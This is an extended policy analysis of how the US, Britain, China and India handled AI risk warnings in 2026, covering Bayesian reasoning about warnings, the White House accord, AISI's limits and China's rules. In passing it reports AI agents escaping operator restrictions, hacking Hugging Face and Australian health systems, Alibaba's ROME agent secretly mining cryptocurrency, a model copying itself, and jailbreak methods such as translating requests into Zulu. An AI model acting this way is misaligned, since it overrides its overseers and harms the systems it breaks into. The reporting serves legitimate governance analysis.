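Officials can't know what an executive really believes, but they can ask how often a company would issue the same warning if there were no danger. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, shows how much the answer affects the weight a warning deserves. The numbers here are invented.

Suppose that an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a danger is real. If it is real, the company will warn about it 90% of the time. If it isn't, the company will warn anyway 60% of the time, because warnings bring attention and perhaps convenient rules. In 1,000 such situations, the danger is real in 100, which produce 90 warnings, and unreal in the other 900, which produce 540. Only 90 of the 630 warnings are true, so the official who hears one should raise the estimate from 10% to about 14%:

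0.1 × 0.9 ÷ (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.14

If companies with nothing to fear warned only 10% of the time, the 900 harmless situations would produce 90 false warnings instead of 540. Half of all warnings would then be true, so the official's estimate should rise to 50%, even though the danger and the wording of the warning are unchanged.

This is why warnings are more persuasive when they require a sacrifice. A company has less reason to give up sales, or an employee a job, when nothing is wrong, so the sacrifice prevents many false alarms. It will probably prevent some true warnings too, but that does less harm than one might expect, because only the ratio between the two rates matters. If both rates in the second example are halved, to 45% and 5%, a warning still raises the estimate to 50%.

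Silence is less reassuring, however, when speaking up is harder. In the example where warning is easy, an official who hears nothing can lower the estimate from 10% to about 3%. When warnings come in 45% of cases where the danger is real and 5% where it is not, silence lowers it only to 6%. Laws that protect whistleblowers make speaking up easier, so officials hear about more real dangers, but each report is somewhat less convincing by itself and someone has to check it.

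Exposing a company's motive for issuing a warning also doesn't, by itself, justify a lower estimate of the danger. If the company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger existed, the warning provides no evidence, and the official's estimate stays at 10% rather than falling to zero. A lower estimate would be justified only if companies warned more often when there was no danger than when there was one. Sacks gave reasons to discount what the executives said, but Trump would have needed evidence about the danger itself to justify the word "hoax", and he offered none.

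Coxon's resignation should carry less weight than the costly warnings, even though it meant giving up a job at a company about to sell shares. If each of a company's 3,000 employees independently has a one-in-3,000 chance of quitting over a false alarm in a given year, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. A series of departures by people who had seen the same evidence would be much harder to dismiss. Giving up a job is also only evidence of sincerity. Coxon may have been sincere and still wrong, and colleagues who work together and read the same things can make the same mistake.

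Chief executives Amodei, Altman and Musk also spoke out within about three days, but Altman and Musk were following Amodei, so an official shouldn't count their statements as three independent pieces of evidence. They were fierce competitors with different politics, which makes a plot between them less likely, but all three sold AI and could gain from seeming responsible. Their statements alone are probably closer to the example in which belief rises to 14%.

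The summer's break-ins deserve more weight because the evidence didn't depend on anyone's motives. Hugging Face discovered the attack on its servers before OpenAI admitted responsibility. The break-ins show that agents can work around their operators' restrictions for days, but they don't show whether a later system could do so permanently or would cause a catastrophe if it did. An official could reasonably have accepted July's loss of control as a fact while still treating Hubinger's 10% as a guess.

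### From "hoax" to accord in fifteen days

On 29 September Trump hosted nearly two dozen technology leaders for lunch at the White House to discuss AI risks, according to Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* (2026). That day he signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with six executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, by then part of his rocket company, SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign.

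The change of course was smaller than it looks. The accord does not require signatories to agree that AI might cause extinction, and it gave Trump something to show voters worried about AI and data centers a few weeks before the midterm elections. It also required no action from Congress, which was deadlocked. According to Kingdon's theory, a government in a hurry takes whatever proposal is ready, and OpenAI had been arguing that same month for independent auditors as a substitute for regulation. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance used the occasion to praise the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

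*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of controls that companies "should" establish. The controls had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the White House task force on AI and agreed to those listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026).

| Layer | What the companies promised in September | What they agreed to in December |
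|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' abilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks; ensure that models do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways | Announce a roadmap and timeline by 31 December; have minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal checks | Have a team confirm that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds | Form the team by 31 December |
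| Outside audit | Have an independent auditor or evaluator assess whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December |
| Board oversight | Have an independent committee of directors receive reports from everyone above and ensure that the company fixes problems | Aim to hold a committee meeting by 31 January 2027 |

The words "during training" matter because they extend the accord to models that a company never plans to sell, while the government's summer measures had covered only models on their way to release. The promise about unintended hacking closely matches the July incidents. Uncontrolled hacking was also one of the four subjects that Shoker thought the talk of extinction was pushing aside. The other three are not among the risks the accord lists.

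The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. According to the text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law, but the companies committed to them either way. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

On the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI." It also gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a legal definition of the new term (Stanciuc, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*, 2026). In the meantime, the order uses the existing definition of AI, as the law firm Wiley explained in *Executive Order Rebrands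 AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Laws, contracts and regulations already in force keep their wording.

The order imposes no safety duties, but it makes warnings harder to state clearly. Researchers use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system that surpasses the best human minds at nearly everything, and many of the fears about extinction concern such a system. Under the borrowed definition, the word also covers a program that recommends films. An official who reads that SI may escape human control has to work out which meaning is intended. Agencies were still using the new term unevenly in December, according to *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026). Trump defended the term on 4 December, but added that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that."

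### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after signing the accord, Trump announced a task force on advanced AI, the Super Intelligence Force. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The three vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency; Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon; and Scott Kupor, a former partner at Andreessen Horowitz who joined the government to run its personnel office. The members include the vice president, the defense and Treasury secretaries, and Sacks (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*).

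The Force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October. It has 120 days from that date, until 12 February 2027, to produce a report that sets out the risks and opportunities of AI and defines the federal government's responsibilities. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord, while Michael is building a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems.

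The Force's leaders had already written to the companies that week, saying that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" of incidents, inadequate fixes or "a failure to take responsibility". The incident they were dealing with involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Expecting companies to report such an incident sets a much lower threshold than California's law, which would probably not require a report because no one was injured. Collecting reports of minor incidents also makes sense, because the early signs that OpenAI overlooked in May looked minor too. But no federal law sets a deadline for notification, so there is no federal standard for what counts as delayed.

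At the same meeting the Force agreed to ask the president's science advisers for a study of AI's dangers. The study is to cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications (those with both civilian and harmful uses), and "model control and accountability." The White House's Action Plan of July 2025 had never named loss of control as a danger, but the request includes it alongside hacking and biological weapons. The choice of advisers is less encouraging to anyone worried about loss of control, because Sacks co-chairs their council.

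The Force improves two of the weak steps between a warning and a response. A head of safety with an alarming result now has an obvious person to call, and a group of senior officials would find it hard to claim that the matter was someone else's responsibility. The Force helps less with checking warnings, since its leaders all have other full-time jobs and the technical staff remain at the renamed CAISI, which still had no permanent director in November. The Force discussed no new laws or rules at the October meeting, so to stop a launch, Clayton would have to rely on persuasion or on powers that other officials already hold.

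### A promise that is "morally binding"

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no new legal requirements, fines or regulator, and it gives no one the right to sue over a missed deadline. Stan noted that the December dates were just as voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. For the board committees, the companies promised only to "aim" to meet.

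Other laws may still make the promises partly enforceable. A company that falsely tells the public it has an outside auditor may be deceiving consumers, which the FTC can pursue. The FTC's chairman is one of the Force's leaders. A company that copies its promises into the safety framework it publishes under California's law can be fined for breaking them. Once Anthropic and OpenAI sell shares to the public, false statements about their audits could count as securities fraud.

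The board committee could be the most useful layer legally. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue directors who ignore serious warning signs. Such suits are hard to win. But after Blue Bell's contaminated ice cream killed three people, the state's supreme court let a suit against the company's directors proceed in 2019 because the board had no system for monitoring food safety. A director who has read an auditor's report on a dangerous model will find it harder to claim ignorance.

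The best argument for an accord without penalties is that the alternative in September 2026 was probably no accord at all. Congress was deadlocked and the president had just called the danger a hoax, yet within fifteen days six rivals had accepted the same controls. They included Meta, which had refused to sign the European Union's code of practice, and xAI, which had signed only part of it. Common promises also make it easier to be cautious, because a company that spends a month fixing its test environment loses less ground if its competitors have to do the same. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) quoted Zuckerberg as calling the accord "a start" that the whole industry could agree to. There were no deadlines in September, so the ones set in December are some evidence that he was right.

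The first objection to the accord concerns its auditors. Each company chooses its own auditor and presumably pays for the work, as with financial audits. But financial auditors follow common standards, and after the Enron scandal of 2001 Congress created a board to inspect them and required executives to certify their companies' accounts under threat of prison. AI auditors have no comparable standards or oversight. The companies gave themselves four weeks to hire an auditor, whereas a draft of California's law would have given the auditing industry until 2030 to grow. The auditors will also be in place a month before the deadline for the internal standards they are supposed to check.

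Critics can also point out that none of the four layers sets a level of danger at which a company must stop, whereas sixteen companies promised in Seoul in 2024 not to release a model if its risks stayed too high. Under the accord, an auditor reports to the board, and the board ensures that the company fixes any problems. No layer requires anyone to tell the government or the public, so a company could receive an audit that found serious problems, decide that it had dealt with them, and launch on schedule.

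The most serious objection to the accord is that it can take the place of a law. Both the companies and legislators who might have voted for mandatory audits can say that the companies already do them. The July 2023 commitments did not stop President Biden from imposing a reporting duty three months later, but Biden wanted such a duty, and Trump has said that he does not.

On balance the accord was worth signing, mainly because it covers what happens inside the companies before a launch, where the worst known incidents began. Its main weakness is that boards can keep the audit results private. Clayton's working group could fix that without a new law by asking each company to send the Force a copy of its auditor's report, and even a refusal would give officials useful information.

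## Britain in 2026: a strong testing institute without power to compel

The day before Trump and six executives signed the accord, Fortune published an unusually plain ranking of AI risks by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's minister for artificial intelligence. A reporter had asked him about Jacob Coxon's warning that AI could kill everyone. Narayan's government runs one of the world's best AI testing bodies but has almost no legal power over the companies whose models it tests.

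### How the minister ranked the risks

When people in AI labs say they are very worried, Narayan replied, "you have to take that seriously." *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that he then ranked the risks. He was "much more focused" on the general rise in cyber risk. Biological and chemical risk came next, which he feared would grow as AI tools spread, followed by models that "go beyond what humans have asked them to do." He thought the "logical loops" needed to turn this last risk into a threat to human existence were "quite significant and severe."

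That last remark is an argument about probability, since a series of events is less likely than any one of them. If extinction requires five steps, and each has a 30% chance of following from the one before, the chance of all five is 0.3⁵, or about one in 400. For Evan Hubinger's estimate of 10%, each step would have to be about 63% likely. So Narayan and Hubinger could agree on the steps and still reach very different conclusions.

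A low probability doesn't settle the ranking, though, because one chance in 400 of killing eight billion people is still an average of about 20 million deaths, more than any plausible cyberattack would cause. Narayan's best answer would be that nobody knows whether the 30% figure is right, and that calculations like this would rank almost any speculative catastrophe above a real one. A minister can also do something this year about a hospital's unpatched servers.

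His spending roughly followed the same order. Three weeks earlier, Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*, had told Parliament of £210 million to protect public services from cyberattacks and £90 million to protect the wider economy from them. Another £115 million was for two programs, one on AI biosecurity and one on responding to incidents involving AI agents. These figures slightly overstate the priority given to cyber risk from AI, because Britain would have needed some of the £300 million even without AI.

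Prime Minister Andy Burnham had sounded more alarmed at the United Nations on 22 September. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Burnham*, a Norwegian report on the speech, said he told governments to listen to the industry's own warnings that AI could threaten humanity. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* quoted his offer to act as an "honest broker" in drawing up global standards, made hours after Trump had told the same assembly that he would resist attempts to rein in AI. Burnham and Narayan did not necessarily disagree, since a prime minister who wants other countries to negotiate has reason to stress the worst case, while Narayan was describing what he worked on. But a developer deciding what to report to Britain could have drawn different conclusions from their statements.

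MI5, the domestic intelligence service, ranked AI mainly by how it helps existing enemies. In his annual threat update on 13 October, its director general, Ken McCallum, described AI as "supercharging" cyber threats and announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre, according to Khanna (2026), in *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*. Khanna also reported that terrorists were already exploiting AI, but Adler (2026), in *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat*, quoted weaker wording from the speech: "terrorists seeking to exploit AI to improve reconnaissance and attack methodologies." McCallum also warned about biological weapons. He did not put escaped models first, which is unsurprising because his agency's job is to watch people.

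Narayan's list left out harms that the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, had described two weeks before he spoke. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the committee's report, covered sexualized deepfakes of women and girls, the profiling of prisoners, and software that flags workers for discipline without good reason. The committee found that the government had concentrated on AI's benefits for growth, although it had taken important steps on national security.

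### What AISI can do by agreement

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models before release only with their developers' permission, and it can then suggest fixes, publish findings and brief ministers. Its measurements help to explain why cyber risk came first in the minister's ranking. AISI results published in May, which Narayan cited in Parliament in September, showed that the length of cyber tasks leading models can handle reliably had been doubling every five months. The newest models were well above that trend.

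AISI cannot demand any of this access. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, explains that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a model before release or hear about an incident. It also doesn't guarantee that a company will act if AISI judges a model to be more dangerous than the company does. If they disagree in this way, AISI can tell a minister, who can call the company.

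AISI had its own accident in the summer of 2026, when an agent it was testing took actions its staff had not intended. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access. It stopped the relevant tests, investigated, published the results and began to tighten its controls, including real-time monitoring. AISI responded better than some of the companies did, but it took these steps voluntarily.

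### The request from Washington

Burnham's speech to the United Nations included a partnership with the United States on AI defense (Stan 2026, *'Rise to this moment'*). Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg.

*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) traces the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. The administration wanted to ensure American systems were secure before the companies shared a model with partners. A senior official told Politico that this was "because they're American companies" and had been the policy for every new frontier model. Anthropic had already kept Mythos 5.1 from AISI, and its launch announcement limited the model to "a set of U.S. organizations."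 The company said it was working with the US government to widen access as quickly as possible.

The American reason has some merit, because a strong hacking model is dangerous to anyone who has not yet patched their software, and each additional tester is another place it could leak from. But British hospitals and banks run much of the same software as American ones and also need time to patch it. The arrangement also makes AISI wait for its American counterpart, even though AISI had about six times the budget. If the US review takes the full 30 days that the June order allows, and the company launches soon afterward, AISI will have little or no time to test the model before the public gets it.

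A British law giving AISI a right of access to new models would have been of limited help. Britain could forbid a company to sell a model there until AISI had tested it, but Anthropic was not selling Mythos 5.1 in Britain. If the US government had turned its request into an export order like the one it sent Anthropic in June, the company would have faced contradictory demands from the two governments and would almost certainly have obeyed the American one. Britain's early access therefore depends on the goodwill of the US government as well as the companies. Three days after Stan's report appeared, Fortune quoted Narayan as saying that Britain was "very uniquely placed compared to any other country" to test models.

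### The October measures

Narayan set out new cyber measures on 12 October. Woollacott (2026) reports in *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that Narayan called it "likely, if not inevitable" that Britain would suffer a major attack like a recent breach of Australian healthcare systems. OpenAI's agents had caused that breach, and Australia's prime minister complained that the company took far too long to reveal it.

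Most of the measures concerned defense. Two pilot projects had used frontier AI to find and fix more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems, and the government planned to extend that work. It also planned to examine how to identify serious AI incidents and near misses. It would consider stronger legal protections in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, then in the House of Lords, and Narayan said it would "legislate wherever necessary."

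The measures asked much less of developers. Tech.eu's *AI minister calls on AI frontier labs to ramp up safety* (2026) reports that Narayan called on the companies to do more, but he gave them no new duty. The bill, as the government described it in November, covers the organizations that attackers target. It tightens the rules for services such as health, energy and water, extends them to data centers and outside IT providers, and requires serious attacks to be reported within 24 hours. If a developer's test agent escaped and broke into a British power company, the power company would have a day to report the attack, but the developer would apparently have no duty to report it.

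Narayan himself told Parliament in September that the organizations affected by the summer's incidents had all met the cybersecurity standards in their jurisdictions, which shows the weakness of this approach. Stricter standards for potential victims will still help, but the mistakes that let the agents out happened outside the affected organizations.

### Ten gaps

The day after Narayan's announcement, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee heard from former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. According to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), its members immediately put that evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, then questioned AISI and senior officials. They agreed their report four weeks later and published it on 18 November.

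In *Guardrails for growth*, the committee cites estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to the growth of British labor productivity. It calculates that the top of that range would be worth up to £38 billion in extra output each year; the same calculation gives about £12 billion for the bottom. The committee argues that Britain will get these benefits only if people trust AI, and that the recent escapes have damaged that trust. Ministers had used similar reasoning when they renamed AISI in 2025, but the committee drew a much stronger conclusion from it.

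It identified ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. In the table they are grouped by the five steps between a warning and a government's response.

| Step | Gaps the committee named | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving the warning | No mandatory incident reporting; too little protection for whistleblowers | The company keeps quiet, and its staff are afraid to speak |
| Checking it | No legal power to get access to models; no independent verification of safety claims; no required safety evidence before release | AISI sees only what the company chooses to provide |
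| Finding someone responsible | None | Several regulators each deal with part of the problem |
| Ranking it | No definition of acceptable harms or risk thresholds | AISI reports a bad result, and nobody has decided how bad is too bad |
| Responding | No power to restrict or halt deployment; too few controls on training, containment and use inside the company; too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse; weak liability and redress | Ministers believe the warning and can only ask the company to wait |

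Britain would at first handle the hypothetical virus finding from the first section fairly well. A worried head of safety could call AISI, which has the staff to check the claim if the company hands over the model. The case would then reach ministers, who have no legal power to delay the launch. If the company refused access, the process would fail earlier, at AISI's check. The committee is right to treat the power to inspect and the power to stop as separate problems.

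The gap in whistleblower protection is probably narrower than the others. British employment law already protects workers who disclose a danger to health or safety in the proper way. But many of the people with alarming evidence work in California, and a British law would do little to protect them.

Open models are the hardest releases to deal with, because a government with the power to halt deployment still cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded. Chinese developers in particular publish open models. Britain could punish a company for publishing an open model only if the company had a presence in Britain, and most of the leading open developers do not need one.

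The committee recommended action on every gap and suggested that Britain might need a combination of five approaches: targeted rules for known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights with remedies for victims, criminal penalties for misusing models, and an international convention. It asked the government for a strategy explaining how old and new laws would work together.

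Of the five, the duty to prevent harm would change the most for developers. British workplace law has imposed a similar duty since 1974, when Parliament required employers to protect people as far as is reasonably practicable instead of trying to list every hazard. A broad duty could cover an escape that no drafter had imagined, whereas California's detailed list of incidents did not cover the attack on Hugging Face. But a company may not know what the duty requires until a court decides, usually after something has gone wrong. Targeted rules are clearer in advance but can miss unforeseen harms, which is a good reason to have both.

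### The prime minister's answer

The government had not formally replied to *Guardrails for growth* by early December, and it normally has two months to do so. Burnham gave a partial answer on 30 November before the Liaison Committee, made up of the MPs who chair Commons committees. Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee that wrote the report, asked him about companies that use AI to improve AI with no human involved.

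Burnham read from a letter that AISI had sent him the day before. AISI had found evidence that AI was speeding up the development of the next models. According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), AISI believed, while "highly uncertain," that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them." AISI also warned that existing safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable proof they would work on more powerful systems, the Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

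Two months after Narayan ranked models that exceed their instructions third, Prime Minister Burnham proposed four principles, with human control first: people must be able to control AI and intervene, developers must be open about risks and quick to report incidents, independent experts must be able to check their work, and AI must serve the public good. He suggested that the experts might be based inside the companies. He also created a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. This fills the empty row in the table, or at least provides a place to send warnings that several departments could claim responsibility for.

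Byrne said that the principles echoed his committee's report, then asked whether the companies would accept them. He pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about how it uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that people in the leading labs, including Anthropic, were becoming worried and had told him that intervention was needed. He did not address the redactions. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he had "asked" companies to be transparent and was "offering" them AISI's help. He announced no new power over developers.

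He had firmer plans for cyber defense, partly because of an attack the previous week on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits. The government thought AI tools had probably enabled the attack. Burnham told MPs that there had been more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of that increase may reflect victims looking harder for signs of AI, but it is too large to dismiss. The recent budget had put another £500 million into testing frontier AI, cyber defenses, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but the government had not published AISI's share. It also promised to amend its cyber bill, though only to require a review of whether the new rules should cover government services.

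### Why there is still no law

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. Replying to an earlier Commons committee, the government agreed that Britain needed AI legislation and said it would "shortly" consult on it, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. It also planned to give AISI a legal basis while keeping the institute's relationship with developers voluntary. In November 2026 Britain still had no law on frontier AI safety.

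The reasons for the delay have changed. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had held the bill back partly to align with the Trump administration. In June 2025 it reported that they wanted a broader bill that would also deal with copyright. Ministers have also preferred to let existing regulators handle AI in their own fields. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's legislative strategy for AI right* calls that approach adaptable, but warns that many regulators lack money, powers and technical staff.

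By September 2026 Narayan was emphasizing that no country could manage these risks alone, and that known security practices would "almost certainly" have prevented the summer's incidents. Neither point is a good reason to delay legislation. If companies had the right precautions available and didn't take them, a law requiring those precautions would be fairly easy to write. Three days before Narayan's statement, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, had sent him a letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), asking whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient, but he did not address the question in his statement. Onwurah also questioned how Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, could take a lobbying role at Anthropic while chairing a public research agency that funds AI work.

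A better argument for delay is that compulsion could damage AISI. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes the institute as treading "a delicate path" as calls for regulation grow. AISI's testers depend on company engineers to explain odd results and to provide versions of a model with the safeguards removed. A company that expects AISI's findings to lead to a fine may have lawyers deal with the institute instead of engineers, and hand over only what the law requires. It might also launch its models later in Britain, or not at all. Even the Commons committee, which wants new powers, says that voluntary cooperation makes AISI's work possible and should be protected.

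Air safety suggests a way to limit that damage. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch can compel people to give evidence, but it does not assign blame, and the law restricts the release of what witnesses tell it. A separate body, the Civil Aviation Authority, regulates airlines. Parliament could similarly leave AISI to test models and give another office the power to demand access or stop a release. Most of the leading companies already deal with an EU office that has been able to demand documents and evaluate models since August, so a British power would not be a big change for them. Some would still become less candid, and nobody can say by how much. But AISI's voluntary access has already failed once, when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, so the present system does not guarantee cooperation either.

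## China, India and international meetings: other rankings of the same risks

Britain worries about models that companies build in another country, while China has jurisdiction over its leading developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu AI. Chinese officials can stop a chatbot from reaching the public, and they have mostly used that power to control what chatbots say about politics.

### What China puts first

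The AI Safety Governance Framework is China's fullest official list of AI dangers. TC260, the standards committee, published a second edition in September 2025 under the direction of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator. The first edition, published a year earlier, warned that AI might one day acquire resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. The second made preventing loss of control one of its basic principles and called for humans to be able to step in and shut a system down.

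The framework also uses "loss of control" for the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons beyond the authorities' control. A Chinese official who promises to keep AI under control may therefore mean control over the model, over its users, or both.

The framework is guidance, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty. Since August 2023, however, binding rules have required any company offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion to pass a security assessment and register with the CAC. The standard for these assessments lists 31 risks that developers must check for, beginning with content that undermines state power or the socialist system. The list does not include a model escaping its developer's control. Developers draw at least 1,000 questions from a test bank, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse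 at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of harmless ones, so a developer can't pass by building a chatbot that refuses everything.

| Danger | Main Chinese measure | Binding on developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Banned political and social content | Assessment and registration before public launch | Yes |
| Cyberattacks and software flaws | Deadlines for reporting incidents and flaws | Yes |
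| Help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons | AI Safety Governance Framework, alongside general weapons laws | The framework is not |
| Loss of control | AI Safety Governance Framework; national emergency plan | No; the plan instructs officials |

China's emergency plan, revised in February 2025, puts AI risks alongside epidemics and cyberattacks. The country's emergency planning has four phases, which are prevention, warning, response and recovery. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* examined how to apply these phases to AI and found that the mechanisms for prevention and warning were still under development. It suggested borrowing from Western developers' safety frameworks, which would give China something like the triggers that Wasil and colleagues recommended for the United States.

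In August 2025 China's cabinet set targets for the use of AI agents and AI-equipped devices of more than 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The framework has no comparable target for testing frontier models. Judged by legal force and measurable goals, China's priorities are political control and adoption first, then cyber risk, then weapons misuse and loss of control. Beijing names loss of control as a risk more openly than the White House did in 2025, but it has imposed few duties to address it.

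### What Chinese developers have to report

A Chinese developer reports to the state through several channels, none designed for frontier risk. It gives the CAC its assessment before launch. If its chatbot produces illegal content, it must stop the output, correct the model and tell the authorities. Since November 2025, ordinary network operators have had four hours to report a fairly serious cybersecurity incident, and operators of critical infrastructure have had one hour. One criterion for "fairly serious" is a direct loss of more than 5 million yuan (about $700,000).

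If the escaped agent from the section on reporting laws had done its $2 million of damage in China, the company it broke into would have had four hours to report the incident. The agent's developer may not have had to report it, because the rule is written for whoever runs the damaged network. Britain's cyber bill also leaves the developer's duty unclear.

The Chinese government wants to learn of software flaws before the public does. A 2021 rule gives companies 48 hours to tell the industry ministry about flaws in their own products, and forbids anyone to give an undisclosed flaw to a foreign organization other than the product's maker. A Chinese company with a model like Mythos could have told OpenBSD's maintainers about their bug, but could not legally have shared such findings with a group of foreign banks and technology firms, as Anthropic's partners could. Microsoft suggested in 2022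 that the rule was helping Chinese state hackers find unpatched flaws. Critics see the same conflict of interest in putting the NSA in charge of model testing.

Much less evidence exists about what officials do with these reports. The registration system is operating, and the CAC had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025. No public record shows Chinese officials delaying a model because it might help make a virus, but such a decision could easily stay secret. Outsiders can, however, test the models. In CAISI's evaluation of September 2025, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI works for a rival government that had told it to look for weaknesses in Chinese AI, but anyone can download the model and repeat the test, and the gap is too big to attribute to bias. A model can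 evidently satisfy China's content rules and still have weak protection against criminals.

### Has a Chinese company sounded the alarm?

Anthropic's Mythos announcement has no well-known Chinese counterpart. The closest thing to a warning from inside a leading Chinese company came from Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, and concerned jobs. At a conference in Wuzhen in November 2025, he said he was optimistic about the technology but pessimistic about its effect on society. He expected AI to take over much human work within 10 to 20 years, and thought technology companies should warn the public about this.

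At the end of 2025, a team linked to Alibaba disclosed a loss-of-control incident in a technical paper. During training, an agent called ROME had opened a hidden connection to an outside computer and used the team's processors to mine cryptocurrency. Nobody had told it to do either. The team found out when Alibaba's firewall raised security alerts. The disclosure came about half a year before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and could have served as an early warning, but it was part of a long paper about training methods and drew little attention for months. The paper does not describe a report to any authority.

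Chinese companies might say less because their models are weaker, because they tell officials in private, or because an executive who publicly predicts catastrophe could get into trouble. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right, so silence from a Chinese company is even less reassuring than silence from an American one, whose staff can at least resign and post about their concerns. Chinese university scientists have spoken more freely. In December 2024, a Fudan University team reported that an Alibaba model, given suitable software tools, copied itself in nine of ten trials.

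### India and the case for development first

The fourth AI summit took place in New Delhi in February 2026, the first in a developing country. Britain had called its meeting a "safety" summit and France had called its own an "action" summit, while India chose "impact." The official themes in New Delhi were people, planet and progress.

India's AI budget allocates far more to computing than to safety. The IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in 2024, has about 103.7 billion rupees (then $1.25 billion) to spend over five years. Some 45.6 billion is for computing, which the government rents to researchers and startups at a subsidized price. "Safe and trusted AI" gets 205 million, or 0.2% of the total. National guidelines from November 2025 say that, other things being equal, responsible innovation should take priority over cautious restraint.

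For many governments this order is sensible. India has no company at the frontier, so an Indian law on training the most powerful models would restrict almost nobody at home and could be hard to enforce abroad. Its likely near-term losses are in technology services. The industry employs more than five million people, and much of it sells the kind of programming and office work that AI now does. A country is also worse off if its farmers and clinics cannot use AI in their own languages, though this harm will not appear in accident reports.

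American companies can make the access problem worse by being cautious about who gets their models. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos gave some of the world's richest firms a head start on patching their software, but a hospital in Nairobi or Dhaka runs much of the same software. To its administrators, a proposal to limit dangerous models to a few trusted organizations sounds like a plan to leave the hospital exposed to attack.

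The weakness of the development-first position is that a country without a frontier developer still faces the risks of frontier AI. An engineered virus would reach India whether or not the country had an AI industry, and automated hacking would do the most harm to hospitals with few security staff. Access to a model doesn't help defenders much if attackers have it too and the defenders have nobody to install patches.

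About 90 countries and international organizations, including the United States, China and Britain, endorsed the summit's declaration. The declaration covered frontier risk only lightly and treated safety mostly as a matter of building trust, which governments could support by sharing tools voluntarily. It did not follow up on the promise companies made in Seoul to stop if risks became intolerable. Separately, leading developers promised to publish aggregate data on how people use their models and to test the models in more languages.

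The language promise also matters for safety, because safeguards tested only in English can fail in other languages. In 2023, Zheng-Xin Yong and colleagues at Brown University got past GPT-4's safeguards 79% of the time by translating harmful requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu.

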